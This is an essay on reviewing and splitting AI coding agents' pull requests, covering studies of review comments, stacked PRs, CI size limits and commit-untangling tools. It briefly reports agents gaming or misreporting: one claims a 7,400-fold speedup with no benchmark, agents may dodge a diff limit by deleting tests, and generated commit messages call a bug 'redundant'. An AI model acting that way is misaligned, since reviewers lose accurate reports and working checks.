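A reviewer has to know code outside the diff to notice a repeated function. Farrag (2026) measured how often reviewers mention such code in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. He took a list of projects from AIDev and also collected newer PRs, up to the end of September 2026. A program then picked out file and function names in review comments and checked whether each one referred to an existing part of the project that the PR hadn't changed.

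One reviewer's whole comment on an agent's change was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file the PR didn't touch. Farrag's program found references of this kind in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agent PRs. To see how many could be coincidences, he looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, and only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched.

In a checked sample of comments on agent PRs, about 82% of the references the program reported were real, but it found only about 59% of the real ones. Correcting for both errors gives a true share of roughly 9%. This share still covers only what reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who opens five other files and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and one who doesn't know about the existing function can't mention it.

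Comments in larger projects were more likely to refer to outside code, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of the rise was between small projects and those with a few thousand files, and the data for larger projects are too imprecise to show whether it continues.

Agents did not clearly differ from people in this respect. In projects with both kinds of PR, the odds rose by a factor of 1.40 on agent PRs and 1.41 on human ones. Some of Farrag's more detailed models show a slightly steeper rise for agents, but others do not. So reviewers need to know the surrounding code whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Agents may still make this harder by increasing the number of changes, since a team that merges more PRs has more new functions to keep track of.

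### Reasons that nobody can give

When a colleague moves a threshold into a settings file, the reviewer can ask why. The colleague may say that the marketing department wants to change the threshold without a new release, which would make the edit reasonable. He may also realise while answering that he had no good reason.

An agent may have made an edit only because it matched a pattern in nearby code, and the session in which it made the edit may be over. A new session can explain the edit from the diff, but that explanation may be unrelated to why the first session made it. The developer who requested the change can say what she asked for, but if she never read the code closely, she can't say why the agent put a particular check in one function rather than another.

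The tool partly determines whether the reviewer has a named developer to question. Copilot and Devin open PRs from their own accounts, while Claude Code PRs, Codex PRs and most Cursor PRs appear under the account of a developer, who is often a member of the project. PRs under a developer's account received 53% of the comments on agent PRs in Farrag's study.

Agents can often carry out a reviewer's request even if they can't explain the original choice. Watanabe and colleagues found that 214 of the 475 merged Claude Code PRs changed between submission and merge. In 88 of those 214, Claude co-wrote some of the later commits. Li and colleagues note that not every agent in AIDev could respond to review comments. When neither the agent nor its user replies, the PR stalls, and two of the 92 rejected Claude Code PRs ended that way.

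None of these studies counts how often a reviewer asks for a reason and gets no usable answer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) does report proposals from a survey of 239 practitioners who had code review experience and had encountered AI-written PRs. These proposals include evidence suited to the risk of the change and a clear owner for the change.

### Polish that costs nothing

A clear description used to be evidence of the author's care as well as an explanation of the code. Writing a good one takes a person time, and somebody who has explained each edit has probably thought about it. Reviewers could reasonably trust such a change a little more and save their effort for the sloppy ones. An agent writes consistent names, tidy comments and a complete-looking description for every change, even when the code is wrong.

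In the matched comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, the median description was 355 words for agent PRs and 56 for human PRs. The researchers suggest that the detail could help reviewers. It could also lead them to check only that the code matches the explanation. The same doubt applies to the annotated changes in the Cisco study.

Agents' descriptions match their code about as closely as people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with diffs using several similarity measures, and agents scored slightly higher than people on all of them. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents scored higher than people when describing single commits (0.72 against 0.68 on their similarity scale) and slightly lower when summarising a whole PR (0.86 against 0.88). A high score means that the text and the code are about the same things, but the description can still be wrong. For example, "orders of 50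 euros or more ship free" would score well even if the code still charged shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros.

Peng and colleagues describe a PR in which an agent claimed to have made the code 7,400 times faster but included no benchmark that could support the number. Among agent PRs that gave any evidence of better performance, 67.2% relied on reasoning about the code's logic and 25% reported benchmark results. For human PRs, the shares were 44.9% and 49%. Reasoning about the code may be correct, but a fluent writer can produce it without running anything.

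To look for signs that this polish affects reviewers, Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort review comments by emotion. Comments on agent PRs were more often neutral, joyful or sad than those on human PRs, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less watchful, so that they miss repeated code.

Their data don't establish this. They measured repetition in one project and tone across many, so they never compared a reviewer's tone with the amount of repetition in the same PR. Reviewers may have noticed a repeated function and pointed it out politely, or may see little point in being angry with a program. The model was also trained on general English and may misclassify the tone of technical remarks such as "Kill this process", which are ordinary in code review.

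The edits reviewers and developers made before merging are more direct evidence of hidden faults. Watanabe and colleagues classified the later edits in the 214 revised Claude Code PRs. Bug fixes appeared in 47.7% of these PRs, documentation changes in 29.0%, refactoring in 27.1% and style corrections in 23.4%. Some of the bugs were in error handling, such as a failed file operation that produced a warning when the program should have stopped. In one PR, the refactoring moved repeated start-up code into a shared module.

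Human PRs needed revision almost as often as agent PRs. Watanabe and colleagues counted a PR as accepted unchanged if it had only one commit when it was merged. By that measure, 54.9% of the merged agent PRs and 58.5% of the merged human PRs were accepted unchanged. Neither this difference nor the differences in the amount of revision were statistically significant. The study didn't classify the revisions to human PRs, so the 47.7% figure for agent PRs can't show that agents introduce more bugs than people.

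CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, reports 10.83 issues per AI-written pull request and 6.45 per human-written one. It counted them with automated tooling, so an "issue" is whatever the tool flags. Longer pull requests also get more issues, even if the code is no worse.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for commits that later turned out to have introduced a bug. Merged agent PRs had about as many of these commits as human PRs, or fewer, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about the faults that have surfaced so far, but it is weaker evidence about problems like a second copy of a discount function, which causes no bug until somebody changes one copy and not the other.

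## Keeping each change small from the start

An agent asked for a whole feature in one request will usually return it as one patch. The engineer can prevent this by dividing the task and agreeing on a plan before the agent starts, which takes less work than sorting out the patch afterwards. If a diff is still too large, CI can reject it.

### Dividing the task

Suppose the online shop wants free delivery to start at 50 euros in Germany and 70 in Ireland. The threshold is currently 50 euros everywhere, and three files contain the number. An engineer could paste the whole request into an agent, or she could first decide which parts of the change she wants to receive separately.

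In 2025, experienced users of coding agents divided the work into small pieces themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) analysed what four of them had written about their work. Armin Ronacher gave his agents PR-sized pieces that he could review. Mitchell Hashimoto avoided asking for a complete feature because he found smaller pieces easier to understand and revise. Peter Steinberger estimated the "blast radius" of a change, meaning how long it would take and how many files it would touch. He warned that making several large changes at once makes separate commits impossible. This was a particular concern for him because he ran three to eight agents at a time, mostly in the same folder, where their edits mix.

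By 2026 many developers were content to let the agent help split work into pieces a person can review. Ververs and colleagues ran a survey in August and September that asked who should do the splitting. Of the 163 agent users who answered, 27% chose the human, 30% chose both equally and 43% chose the agent. Among developers who didn't use agents, 55% chose the human. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, so the percentages don't describe developers in general. The answers are also opinions, and don't show whether agents divide tasks well.

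### Agreeing a plan

The engineer then asks the agent to write a plan but no code. Hashimoto did this for anything non-trivial and read the plan before letting the agent continue. A useful plan lists the PRs in order, the files each one should touch, what is out of scope, and any rule that several parts must follow. For the shop, one such rule is whether the threshold applies before or after discounts.

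Simon Willison, another of the four developers, reported that code built from his own detailed specification took much less effort to review. That is one person's experience, but there is some evidence that projects often reject agents' work for reasons that could have come up during planning. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, read 60 agent PRs, half of them merged. Disagreement over design was the main reason for rejection in 10 of the 30 unmerged PRs, ahead of incomplete solutions (7) and failing CI (2). They chose some of the 60 deliberately, so the one-third share is not an estimate for agent PRs as a whole.

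### One purpose per PR

A PR has more than one purpose if the team might want to accept or revert one part without the other. A test belongs with the code it tests. By this rule the delivery feature divides into five PRs, with illustrative sizes:

| PR | Purpose | Changed lines | Files | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the three thresholds into one settings file, with no change in behaviour | 60 | 5 | The existing delivery tests pass without edits |
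| 2 | Add a table of thresholds by country and a function to look them up | 70 | 2 | Germany gives 50, Ireland 70, an unlisted country 50 |
| 3 | Make the checkout use the new function, behind a switch that is off | 50 | 3 | A 60-euro order to Ireland ships free with the switch off and costs 5 euros to deliver with it on |
| 4 | Show on the basket page how much more the customer must spend, behind the same switch | 90 | 4 | A 60-euro basket for Ireland shows 10 euros to go |
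| 5 | Turn the switch on and delete the old rule | 40 | 5 | For 20 sample baskets, the page promises free delivery exactly when the checkout charges nothing |

The switch is a setting that lets the team merge PRs 3 and 4 before customers see any difference. The shop works after every merge, so a developer can still bisect the history. The drawback is that two versions of the rule exist side by side until someone finishes PR 5.

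The five PRs change 310 lines in total, so even combined they would be under SmartBear's 400-line maximum. Splitting them helps mainly because the reviewer knows what to look for in each one. Any change in what a customer pays is a mistake in PR 1, but PR 3 is meant to change what some customers pay. If the two were combined, the reviewer would have to work out which standard applies to each line.

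### Standing instructions and a limit in CI

Most coding agents read a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, when a session starts. For the shop it might contain:

```
Make only the change that the task describes.
List other problems you notice. Do not fix them.
Do not mix refactoring with a change in behaviour.
Stop and ask if the diff passes 200 lines or 8 files.
Every commit must build and pass the tests.
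```

The second line covers extras such as the renamed function in the six-file delivery fix. The agent can still report them, and the engineer can make each one a separate task.

An agent may not follow such rules reliably. Steinberger got a mostly clean commit history after revising his instruction file many times, until it reached about 800 lines. Research on instruction files in general has found little or inconsistent benefit. Farrag cites two 2026 studies. In Gloaguen and colleagues, the files barely changed success on benchmark tasks but raised the cost. In Arabat and Sayagh, adding a file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. These outcomes don't measure diff size, so a rule about size may do better or worse.

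CI can enforce a limit whether or not the agent followed its instructions. On GitHub, this short script counts added and deleted lines and fails above 400:

```
git diff --numstat "origin/$GITHUB_BASE_REF...HEAD" \
    -- . ':!package-lock.json' |
  awk '{ n += $1 + $2 } END { exit (n > 400) }'
```

It skips `package-lock.json`, a long file that a package manager generates. It compares the PR with the branch it will merge into, which matters once PRs build on one another.

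The script counts a 300-line rename as 300 deletions and 300 additions, so it will reject that harmless change but accept a one-character change to a price. A team therefore needs to let a named person override it and give a reason. An agent that sees only "diff too large" may also get under the limit by deleting tests or cutting the patch at an arbitrary point, so the error message should send it back to the plan. Even then, the check runs only after the agent has written the code, and somebody has to split a finished patch.

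### Building a stack

PR 2 needs the settings file from PR 1. If the engineer waits for each review before starting the next part, the feature could take weeks. Stacked PRs let her continue. She creates the first branch from the main line, the second from the first, and so on:

```
main
 └─ 1-settings
     └─ 2-countries
         └─ 3-checkout
             └─ 4-basket
                 └─ 5-switch-on
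```

She then opens five PRs. For each one, she sets the base, which is the branch GitHub compares it with, to the branch below. The page for PR 3 then shows only its own 50 changed lines. If she left the base as `main`, the page would show about 180, because the branch also contains the changes from PRs 1 and 2.

Several people can now review at the same time, although an approval of PR 3 is provisional while PR 1 can still change. Suppose the reviewer of PR 1 remembers a fourth threshold in the invoicing code, which the agent missed. The engineer, or the agent, adds a commit to `1-settings`. The four branches above still contain the old version, so she runs:

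```
git switch 5-switch-on
git rebase --update-refs 1-settings
```

A rebase replays commits on a new starting point. Here Git replays the commits of PRs 2 to 5 on the corrected `1-settings` and moves the branch names to the replayed commits. If PR 3 edits a line that the correction also changed, Git stops and she has to resolve the conflict.

She then has to upload four rewritten branches. Git rejects an ordinary upload because it would discard the old commits, so she uses a force push, which replaces each branch's history on the server. CI tests the four PRs again, and their reviewers have to check whether the parts they approved have changed. She can avoid the force pushes by merging each branch into the one above it, but this adds merge commits.

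Merging goes from the bottom up. After PR 1 reaches `main`, she changes the base of PR 2 to `main`. If the project squashes commits when it merges, `main` now holds the content of PR 1 in a new commit that Git doesn't match with the original ones. PR 2 may then list those edits a second time. She removes them by replaying only what comes after `1-settings`:

```
git fetch
git rebase --update-refs --onto origin/main 1-settings 5-switch-on
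```

She repeats this for each PR. It is easy to merge PR 2 by mistake while its base is still `1-settings`. If PR 1 has already been merged, GitHub marks PR 2 as merged too, but its code never reaches `main`.

Few people want to do this by hand for every feature. Gerrit, a code review tool used by OpenStack and Wikimedia, links dependent changes automatically, and add-ons such as Graphite and ghstack manage stacks on GitHub. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub had also built its own support, which was then in private preview.

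### What stacks cost

Belhouchette and colleagues studied 29,580 stacks, which Gerrit calls relation chains, in 15 open-source projects. In 12 of the projects, the median stack had just two changes. The share of changes that belonged to a stack rose over time in ten projects and fell in four.

A stacked change took a median of 2.6 times as long to finish review as a single change of similar size. That headline figure owes a lot to the largest changes. For changes of 30 to 99 lines, which is the size of everything in the shop's stack, the gap depended on where the project was hosted:

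| Median review time, 30–99 lines | Stacked | Single |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStack | 324 hours | 180 hours |
| Wikimedia | 20 hours | 11 hours |
| ONAP | 25 hours | 25 hours |

In Wikimedia's projects, stacked changes under 30 lines actually finished sooner than single ones.

Without a stack, the shop would submit one change of 310 lines, so single changes of 100 to 999 lines are a fairer comparison. Those took a median of 52 hours in ONAP, about twice as long as each small stacked change, but only 4 hours in Wikimedia. A stack is also unfinished until its last part merges. And developers may choose stacks for harder tasks, which would take longer with or without a stack. The data don't support a general claim that stacking slows or speeds up review.

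Some problems do come from the dependency itself. Changes in the middle of a stack had the longest median review times in all three groups of projects, probably because they wait for the changes below them while comments continue to arrive. About a third of stacked changes (33.5%) moved to a different parent before the end of review. If the lowest change fails, the changes above it can't merge. One ONAP reviewer told an author that his change couldn't merge because somebody had abandoned its parent.

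More test runs are another likely drawback, but the size of the increase is doubtful. In OpenStack, stacked changes of 30 to 99 lines had a median of 12 CI jobs, compared with zero for single changes. OpenStack tests every revision, so a median of zero suggests a problem with the researchers' count.

They advise teams to concentrate on the lowest change in a stack, because when that change needed a lot of review, the changes above it tended to as well. The correlation (0.43 to 0.61, depending on the measure) could just mean that difficult features are difficult throughout. A better reason to follow the advice is that a late correction to PR 1 makes the engineer rebuild the four PRs above it, while a correction to PR 5 affects no other PR.

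### Size, merging and conflicts in agent PRs

Maintainers merge large agent PRs less often than small ones. Nachuma and Zibran found this in AIDev's 33,596 curated PRs after allowing for which agent wrote the change and whether anyone reviewed it. Farrag reports similar results from two other studies. In one, Ehsani and colleagues (2026) found that larger changes were merged less often. In the other, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) examined how size relates to merging and to friction in review, and found a negative relation for every agent.

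PRs with a force push during review also merged less often. Nachuma and Zibran suggest that rewriting the history disrupts the reviewer's understanding of the change. This could be a problem for stacks on GitHub, where routine updates usually need force pushes. But their data don't distinguish an orderly rebase from an agent discarding its work and starting again, so the result may not apply to stacks. Changing test files made no significant difference to a PR's chance of merging.

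Small PRs might also avoid merge conflicts, which arise when two branches change the same lines and Git can't combine the changes. In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merges for 107,026 agent PRs and found conflicts in 27.7%. They sorted the PRs into ten groups by size. The conflict rate was about 9.9% in the group with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. It levelled off at 32% to 33% for medians from 46 to 185 lines and was slightly lower for the largest PRs.

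These figures give little reason to expect fewer conflicts from splitting. If a developer splits a 185-line change into four PRs of about 46 lines, each PR has roughly the same 32% risk of conflict as the original. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one conflict would be 1 − 0.68⁴, or about 79%. The risks are surely not independent, and small PRs that merge quickly have less time to conflict with other people's work. But Ogenrwot and Businge examined only unmerged PRs, so their sample leaves out the ones that merged quickly. It also contains no human PRs for comparison.

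### Why merge rate is a poor measure of reviewability

Merge rate depends on the quality of the code, the project's need for the change and the reviewer's standards, as well as on how easy the change is to review. If an agent submits a four-line PR with an obvious mistake and the reviewer rejects it within a minute, the merge rate falls even though the PR was easy to review. The rate rises when someone approves a 6,000-line PR after four minutes.

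Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined why 353 agent PRs were rejected. In 35.7% of cases, the agent had clearly failed; for example, tests broke or a reviewer commented that the code didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another PR or going untouched for a long time. The other 33.1% had no visible reason. Reviewers may have closed some of those because they were too big to read, but we can't tell from the record.

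Merges are just as hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged PRs that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or made one. This was true of 165 of the 167 Codex PRs, but only 11 of the 49 Copilot PRs. In the larger sample that Nachuma and Zibran used, projects merged 82.6% of Codex PRs, at least half of them within about an hour of opening, but only 43.0% of Copilot PRs. Merge rates can't show whether Codex wrote better code, received easier tasks, or had users who merged their own agent's work without looking at it closely.

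An experiment with planted defects could measure reviewability directly, as Baum and colleagues did for human changes. One group would review a feature as a single PR and another as a stack, and the researchers would count the defects each group found. None of these studies of agent PRs ran such an experiment.

### The objection that small diffs hide the design

John Bristowe of Octopus Deploy, a deployment-tool company, doubts that splitting large changes helps. In *Code review is theater now*, he asks whether a 40,000-line change is any better as 4,000 ten-line diffs. He argues that a reviewer can read every diff and still not know whether the change is right, because she took no part in the reasoning behind it. Someone would also have to approve all 4,000 diffs.

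This can happen even in the shop's stack of five PRs. Suppose the checkout in PR 3 compares the threshold with the total after discounts, while the basket page in PR 4 uses the total before discounts. The basket page promises free delivery to a customer in Ireland with a 75-euro basket and a 10-euro voucher, but the checkout calculates 65 euros and charges her for delivery. Both diffs look sensible, and both pass their own tests because neither test includes a voucher. A reviewer who saw all 310 lines together might have noticed that the two parts use different totals.

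The usual reply is to review the design before anyone writes code. If the plan specifies the total after discounts, the reviewers of both PRs can check the code against it. Each PR description should also summarize what the five parts of the stack do together, where this one belongs, and which rules they share. Before the first merge, one person should read the combined diff (`git diff main...5-switch-on`) and run a test that crosses the PR boundaries. The test in PR 5 does this if at least one sample basket has a voucher.

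This reply works only for problems that someone thought of. If nobody mentioned discounts during planning, the discount rule is missing from the plan, the summary and probably the tests. Teams don't reliably hold such discussions either. Farrag cites a study by Paixao and colleagues (2021), in which developers discussed the architectural effect of only about a third of the changes that significantly altered a system's structure. That study predates coding agents, which can produce such changes much faster.

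Plans also go out of date. If the agent discovers in PR 3 that the checkout doesn't know the customer's country until after payment, the design has to change, and approval of the original plan no longer covers what the team is building. Somebody has to update the plan and tell the reviewers of the other parts. An agent can rewrite the summary in seconds, but a person still has to check it against the code.

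Design review also doesn't reduce the number of approvals. One person can read the combined diff of five small PRs, but reading the combined diff of 4,000 means reading the original 40,000 lines. A team that merges stacks of that size has to decide which parts a person will read.

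## Splitting a finished patch into separate commits

Even with an agreed plan, an agent may return a whole feature as one patch. The engineer can then divide it into commits without changing the final code. Researchers call this untangling, and they were working on it well before coding agents arrived because people also mix purposes in a single change. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, read 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 17% served more than one purpose. The estimates in *Atomizer* (2026) range from 11% to 40%. It gives the example of a commit from the Pulumi project that mixed bug fixes with new features in 131 changed regions across 24 files.

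A developer can do the job by hand in Git:

```
git branch original
git reset "$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)"
git add -p       # choose the hunks for one commit
git commit       # repeat these two until nothing is left
git diff original HEAD
```

The first two commands save a copy of the branch and turn its commits back into uncommitted changes. New files need an ordinary `git add`. The last command prints nothing if the new commits together make the same changes as the original patch.

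With 131 regions, this could take an afternoon, so most of the research is about automating it. Tao and Kim's program separated pure formatting changes and grouped lines that depended on one another or had changed in the same way. It divided 54 of 78 mixed changes exactly as three people had agreed to divide them. Recent tools use language models. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, 2025) describes one in which one agent looks for dependencies in the code, another looks for looser connections, and a third reconciles their answers.

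### What counts as a valid split

Call the project before the patch *V*₀ and the project after it *V*\*. A tool divides the patch's hunks into groups *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ and puts the groups in order, so that each becomes a commit. Lin and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues define a valid result in nearly the same way:

- Every hunk belongs to exactly one group, and no group is empty.
- Git can apply each group to the version before it, which gives *V*ᵢ = apply(*V*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).
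- The last version, *V*ₖ, equals *V*\*.

Lin and colleagues deliberately left purpose out of these conditions, because one developer may keep a small clean-up with the bug fix that prompted it while another separates the two. A single commit containing every change therefore counts as valid, and so does a random grouping if it applies cleanly. Twelve hunks, the median in their sample, can be grouped into an ordered series of commits in about 28 billion ways.

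Some hunks need to be split between commits. Lin and colleagues found that 2.3% of hunks contained lines from more than one of the original commits. A new file is also a single hunk in a diff, even if it contains three features.

### Edits that have to stay together

Git can apply a commit that leaves the program unable to run. The storage example from Jiang and colleagues has three hunks: A edits the logging, B edits the table of backends, and C edits the default. The program crashes if it has only one of B and C, so committing them separately fails in either order. Counting both grouping and order, there are 13 ways to commit the three hunks, but only three keep the program working after every commit: all three hunks together, A followed by B and C together, or B and C together followed by A.

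Jiang and colleagues therefore add a condition. If *R*(*V*) is 1 when version *V* runs and 0 when it doesn't, then *R*(*V*ᵢ) must be 1 after every commit. For Python projects they count a version as running if the test program pytest can find and load its tests. That is a low bar, since a test can load and then fail. A team can apply the same check to commits it has split by hand:

```
git rebase --exec "pytest --collect-only" \
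    "$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)"
```

Git replays the commits one at a time, runs the check after each, and stops at the first failure.

### How RucTangle splits a patch

RucTangle, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, puts a coding agent in charge of the grouping and tests what it proposes:

1. The agent reads the patch and the project, then submits an ordered list of at most 20 commits, each with a message. It can cut up a large change, such as a new file with several features.
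2. RucTangle checks that every change appears exactly once. It then applies the commits in order and tries to load the tests after each.
3. If a version doesn't load, RucTangle first tries another order. Suppose the first commit imports the shop's new settings file and the third creates it. Moving the third to the front solves the problem without regrouping anything.
4. If reordering fails, a new agent session receives the plan and the error message and can regroup the changes. RucTangle allows two such sessions.
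5. If a version still doesn't load, RucTangle merges the commit with the next one, and continues merging until the result loads.

The merging step always succeeds if the finished patch loads, because at worst it combines everything into one commit. Tests need to measure how much of the split remains after merging.

Jiang and colleagues tried it on 131 patches that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 100 Python projects. The median patch added 350 lines and deleted 26, in 21 hunks and seven files. They compared RucTangle with four other methods:

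| Method | Basis for grouping | Mean commits per patch | Histories that run after every commit | Tests that break along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FileSplit | One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| HunkSplit | One commit per hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | Code dependencies and a language model | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | Language models that infer purposes | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
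| RucTangle | An agent, with checks | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

Between 20.6% and 37.4% of the other methods' histories contained at least one version that didn't load. RucTangle reduced fewer than 1% of the patches to a single commit and took less than five minutes per patch on average. The last column gives the share of tests that pass on the finished code but go from passing to failing at an earlier commit. RucTangle did well on this measure even though it doesn't check whether tests pass.

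The comparison is somewhat unfair to Atomizer because its developers tested it on C# and Java, and Jiang and colleagues had to adapt it to Python and choose the order of its commits themselves. RucTangle's splits are uneven too. On average, a single commit in a RucTangle history accounted for 55% of the tests that the patch made pass, compared with 61% or more for the other methods. A reviewer may therefore still receive most of the new behaviour in one commit.

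HunkSplit made the most commits and had the lowest share of runnable histories. People can also split changes too much. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* mentions a developer who submitted 500 separate patches for edits to one file, which made him unpopular. According to *Submitting patches*, in the same documentation, a single change that touches many files belongs in one patch.

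### Finding a fault with git bisect

Suppose RucTangle has split a patch into eight commits. A delivery test passed before the patch and fails after it, and the fault is in commit 6. `git bisect` starts in the middle:

| Version tested | Result | Commits that could contain the fault |
|---|---|---|
| After commit 4 | Passes | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| After commit 6 | Fails | 5, 6 |
| After commit 5 | Passes | 6 |

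A straight line of eight commits always takes three tests, since log₂ 8 = 3. Real histories often have branches, and *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) explains how Git then chooses which commit to test. For each commit, Git counts *X*, the number of remaining candidates up to and including that commit. Testing the commit leaves *X* candidates if it is faulty and *N* − *X* if it works, where *N* is the total number of remaining candidates. Git picks the commit for which the smaller of these two numbers is largest.

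In one of Couder's examples, a three-commit branch merges with a two-commit branch, and three more commits follow. Git first tests the end of the three-commit branch, which leaves either three or five candidates. The whole search takes two to four tests.

`git bisect run` tests versions with a script. Exit code 0 marks a version as good, 125 skips it, and any other code from 1 to 127 marks it as bad. A Python program that crashes on loading exits with code 1, so if hunks B and C of the storage patch are in separate commits, a simple script will report the version between them as bad, and Git may identify the wrong commit. The script can avoid this by returning 125 when the program doesn't load. But if the version after commit 5 is the one that doesn't load, the search above ends with two possible commits and the message "We cannot bisect more!"

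Skipping works badly when many versions in a row are broken. Couder notes that this is common, because a developer may fix a broken build only after many more commits. The search also assumes that a fault stays once it appears. If a test fails after commit 2, passes after commit 3 and fails again after commit 6, the result depends on which versions Git happens to test. This is why the 1.7% in RucTangle's results matters as well as the 100%.

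Couder quotes Andreas Ericsson, whose team cut the average time between a bug report and its fix from 142.6 hours to 16.2 after moving to Git. The team was also writing more tests by then, so bisecting can't explain the whole improvement. A team loses this benefit of a split patch if it squashes the commits when it merges the PR, because a developer who bisects later will find one commit instead of the eight the reviewer saw.

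### Repairing faults with a split history

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a split history helps an agent repair a faulty patch. They collected 453 agent-written patches that had caused working tests to fail. Another agent then had to make those tests pass again without breaking others. In one condition it received only the faulty code. In another it also received RucTangle's commits and the commit that `git bisect` had identified.

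| Repair model | Successful without history | Successful with RucTangle | Patches × attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% | 453 × 3 |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% | 453 × 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% | 150 × 1 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% | 150 × 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% | 150 × 1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% | 150 × 1 |

The gains for Qwen3-Coder-Next and Nemotron are based on the most data. GPT-6-Luna made 73 repairs instead of 75, a decline that could easily be due to chance. The three models that already repaired at least half the patches gained little or nothing, but six models are too few to establish a pattern.

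All six models fixed the original failures more often when they had the history, but five also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed every original failure in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but introduced new ones in 43.3%, up from 34.0%.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the commits from the effect of knowing which one to suspect. Histories from Armchr and Atomizer came without a bisect result and raised success by at most 1.9 percentage points, so the bisect result may account for much of RucTangle's larger gain. In another comparison, Jiang and colleagues merged neighbouring commits at random until half were left, then reran the search. Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. Merging made the suspect commit larger and its message longer, and either could explain the drop.

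The commit messages could help or mislead. In a project that reads XML files, an agent had added a call that marked an element as processed but also erased the element's contents too early. Qwen deleted the call when it didn't have the history, which broke three other tests. When given the history, it used the commit message's description of the call's purpose and moved the call to a later line.

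In another project, an agent had deleted code that put line breaks at the end of the help text. The generated message described those line breaks as "redundant". In one attempt, Qwen found the deletion and repeatedly proposed restoring the code, but it went back to the message each time and ran out of steps without changing anything. A human reviewer could be misled in the same way, because the tool writes the message from the finished code and may present a mistake as a deliberate improvement.

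### Comparing an agent's commits with a developer's

The code can run after every commit even if the commits group the changes badly. AtomicCommitBench, the test by Lin and colleagues, measures how well an agent groups changes. For each of the 800 combined diffs, the agent has to divide the hunks into commits. It sees the diff and the project as it was before the changes, but not the developer's original commits or their messages.

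The score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It considers every pair of hunks and asks whether the agent and the developer agree on keeping the two together or apart. It then corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

ARI = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a patch has three hunks for the delivery fix and three for a renamed function, and the agent puts one delivery hunk in the rename commit. Six hunks form 15 pairs. The agent and the developer agree on ten of them, keeping four together and six apart. Random groups of the same sizes would agree on 7.6 pairs on average. The score is (10 − 7.6)/(15 − 7.6), or 0.32. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the agent put everything in one commit.

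A single misplaced hunk in six thus costs two-thirds of the score. With twelve hunks, six for each purpose, the same mistake leaves 0.66.

| Agent or rule | Mean ARI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 |
| One commit per file | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.29 |

Two of the four agents did worse than the simple rule of making one commit per file. On the hardest cases, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.41, but Kimi fell to 0.12. At least 98.8% of the steps applied cleanly for every method except random grouping, so whether steps apply cleanly is almost no help in judging a split's quality.

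That near-perfect figure also depends on a repair by Lin and colleagues, who put any missing hunks in a final commit before scoring. Kimi assigned every hunk exactly once in only 550 of the 800 cases, against 798 for GPT-5.4. Without the repair, the commits would leave out any code in the missing hunks, which is a good reason to compare the result with the original patch every time.

Agents repeatedly put unrelated hunks in one commit because they were in the same file, and attached tests and helper code to the nearest edit instead of the change they supported. In one case, a patch contained a timeout fix, a refactoring of the code that reads command-line options, and a version number update. The fix was spread over several files, one of which also contained part of the refactoring. Hints about which hunks depended on each other raised MiniMax's score to 0.38 and Kimi's to 0.34 but did not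 change the scores of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.

Putting a hunk in the wrong commit can be worse for a reviewer than not splitting the patch at all. If the corrected comparison in the delivery code ends up in a commit called "Rename function", the reviewer has reason to skim the one line that changes what customers pay.

Some low scores may reflect flaws in the developers' commits more than mistakes by the agent. In the earlier example, the developer forgot a configuration line and added it in a separate commit a day later. An agent that groups the line with its feature produces a better history but gets a lower score. Lin and colleagues also found that the splits produced by GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 matched each other (0.59) more closely than either matched the developers' commits. The two models may have found a reasonable alternative, or they may make the same mistakes.

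For a measure that doesn't depend on the developer's choices, Lin and colleagues removed one commit at a time from the finished code and ran the tests. In a good history, each failing test should fail for only one of the removed commits. This held for 91.7% of failures with GPT-5.4's commits and 92.2% with the developers' own. Only 151 of the 800 cases had suitable tests, but on those GPT-5.4's commits were about as easy to undo separately as the developers'.

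Older scores for untangling tools are probably too high because researchers have often made their test cases by combining unrelated commits, which tend to involve different files and names. A simple program that grouped hunks by shared words scored 0.33 higher on cases Lin and colleagues built this way than on real work by one developer.

### Do separate changes help a reviewer?

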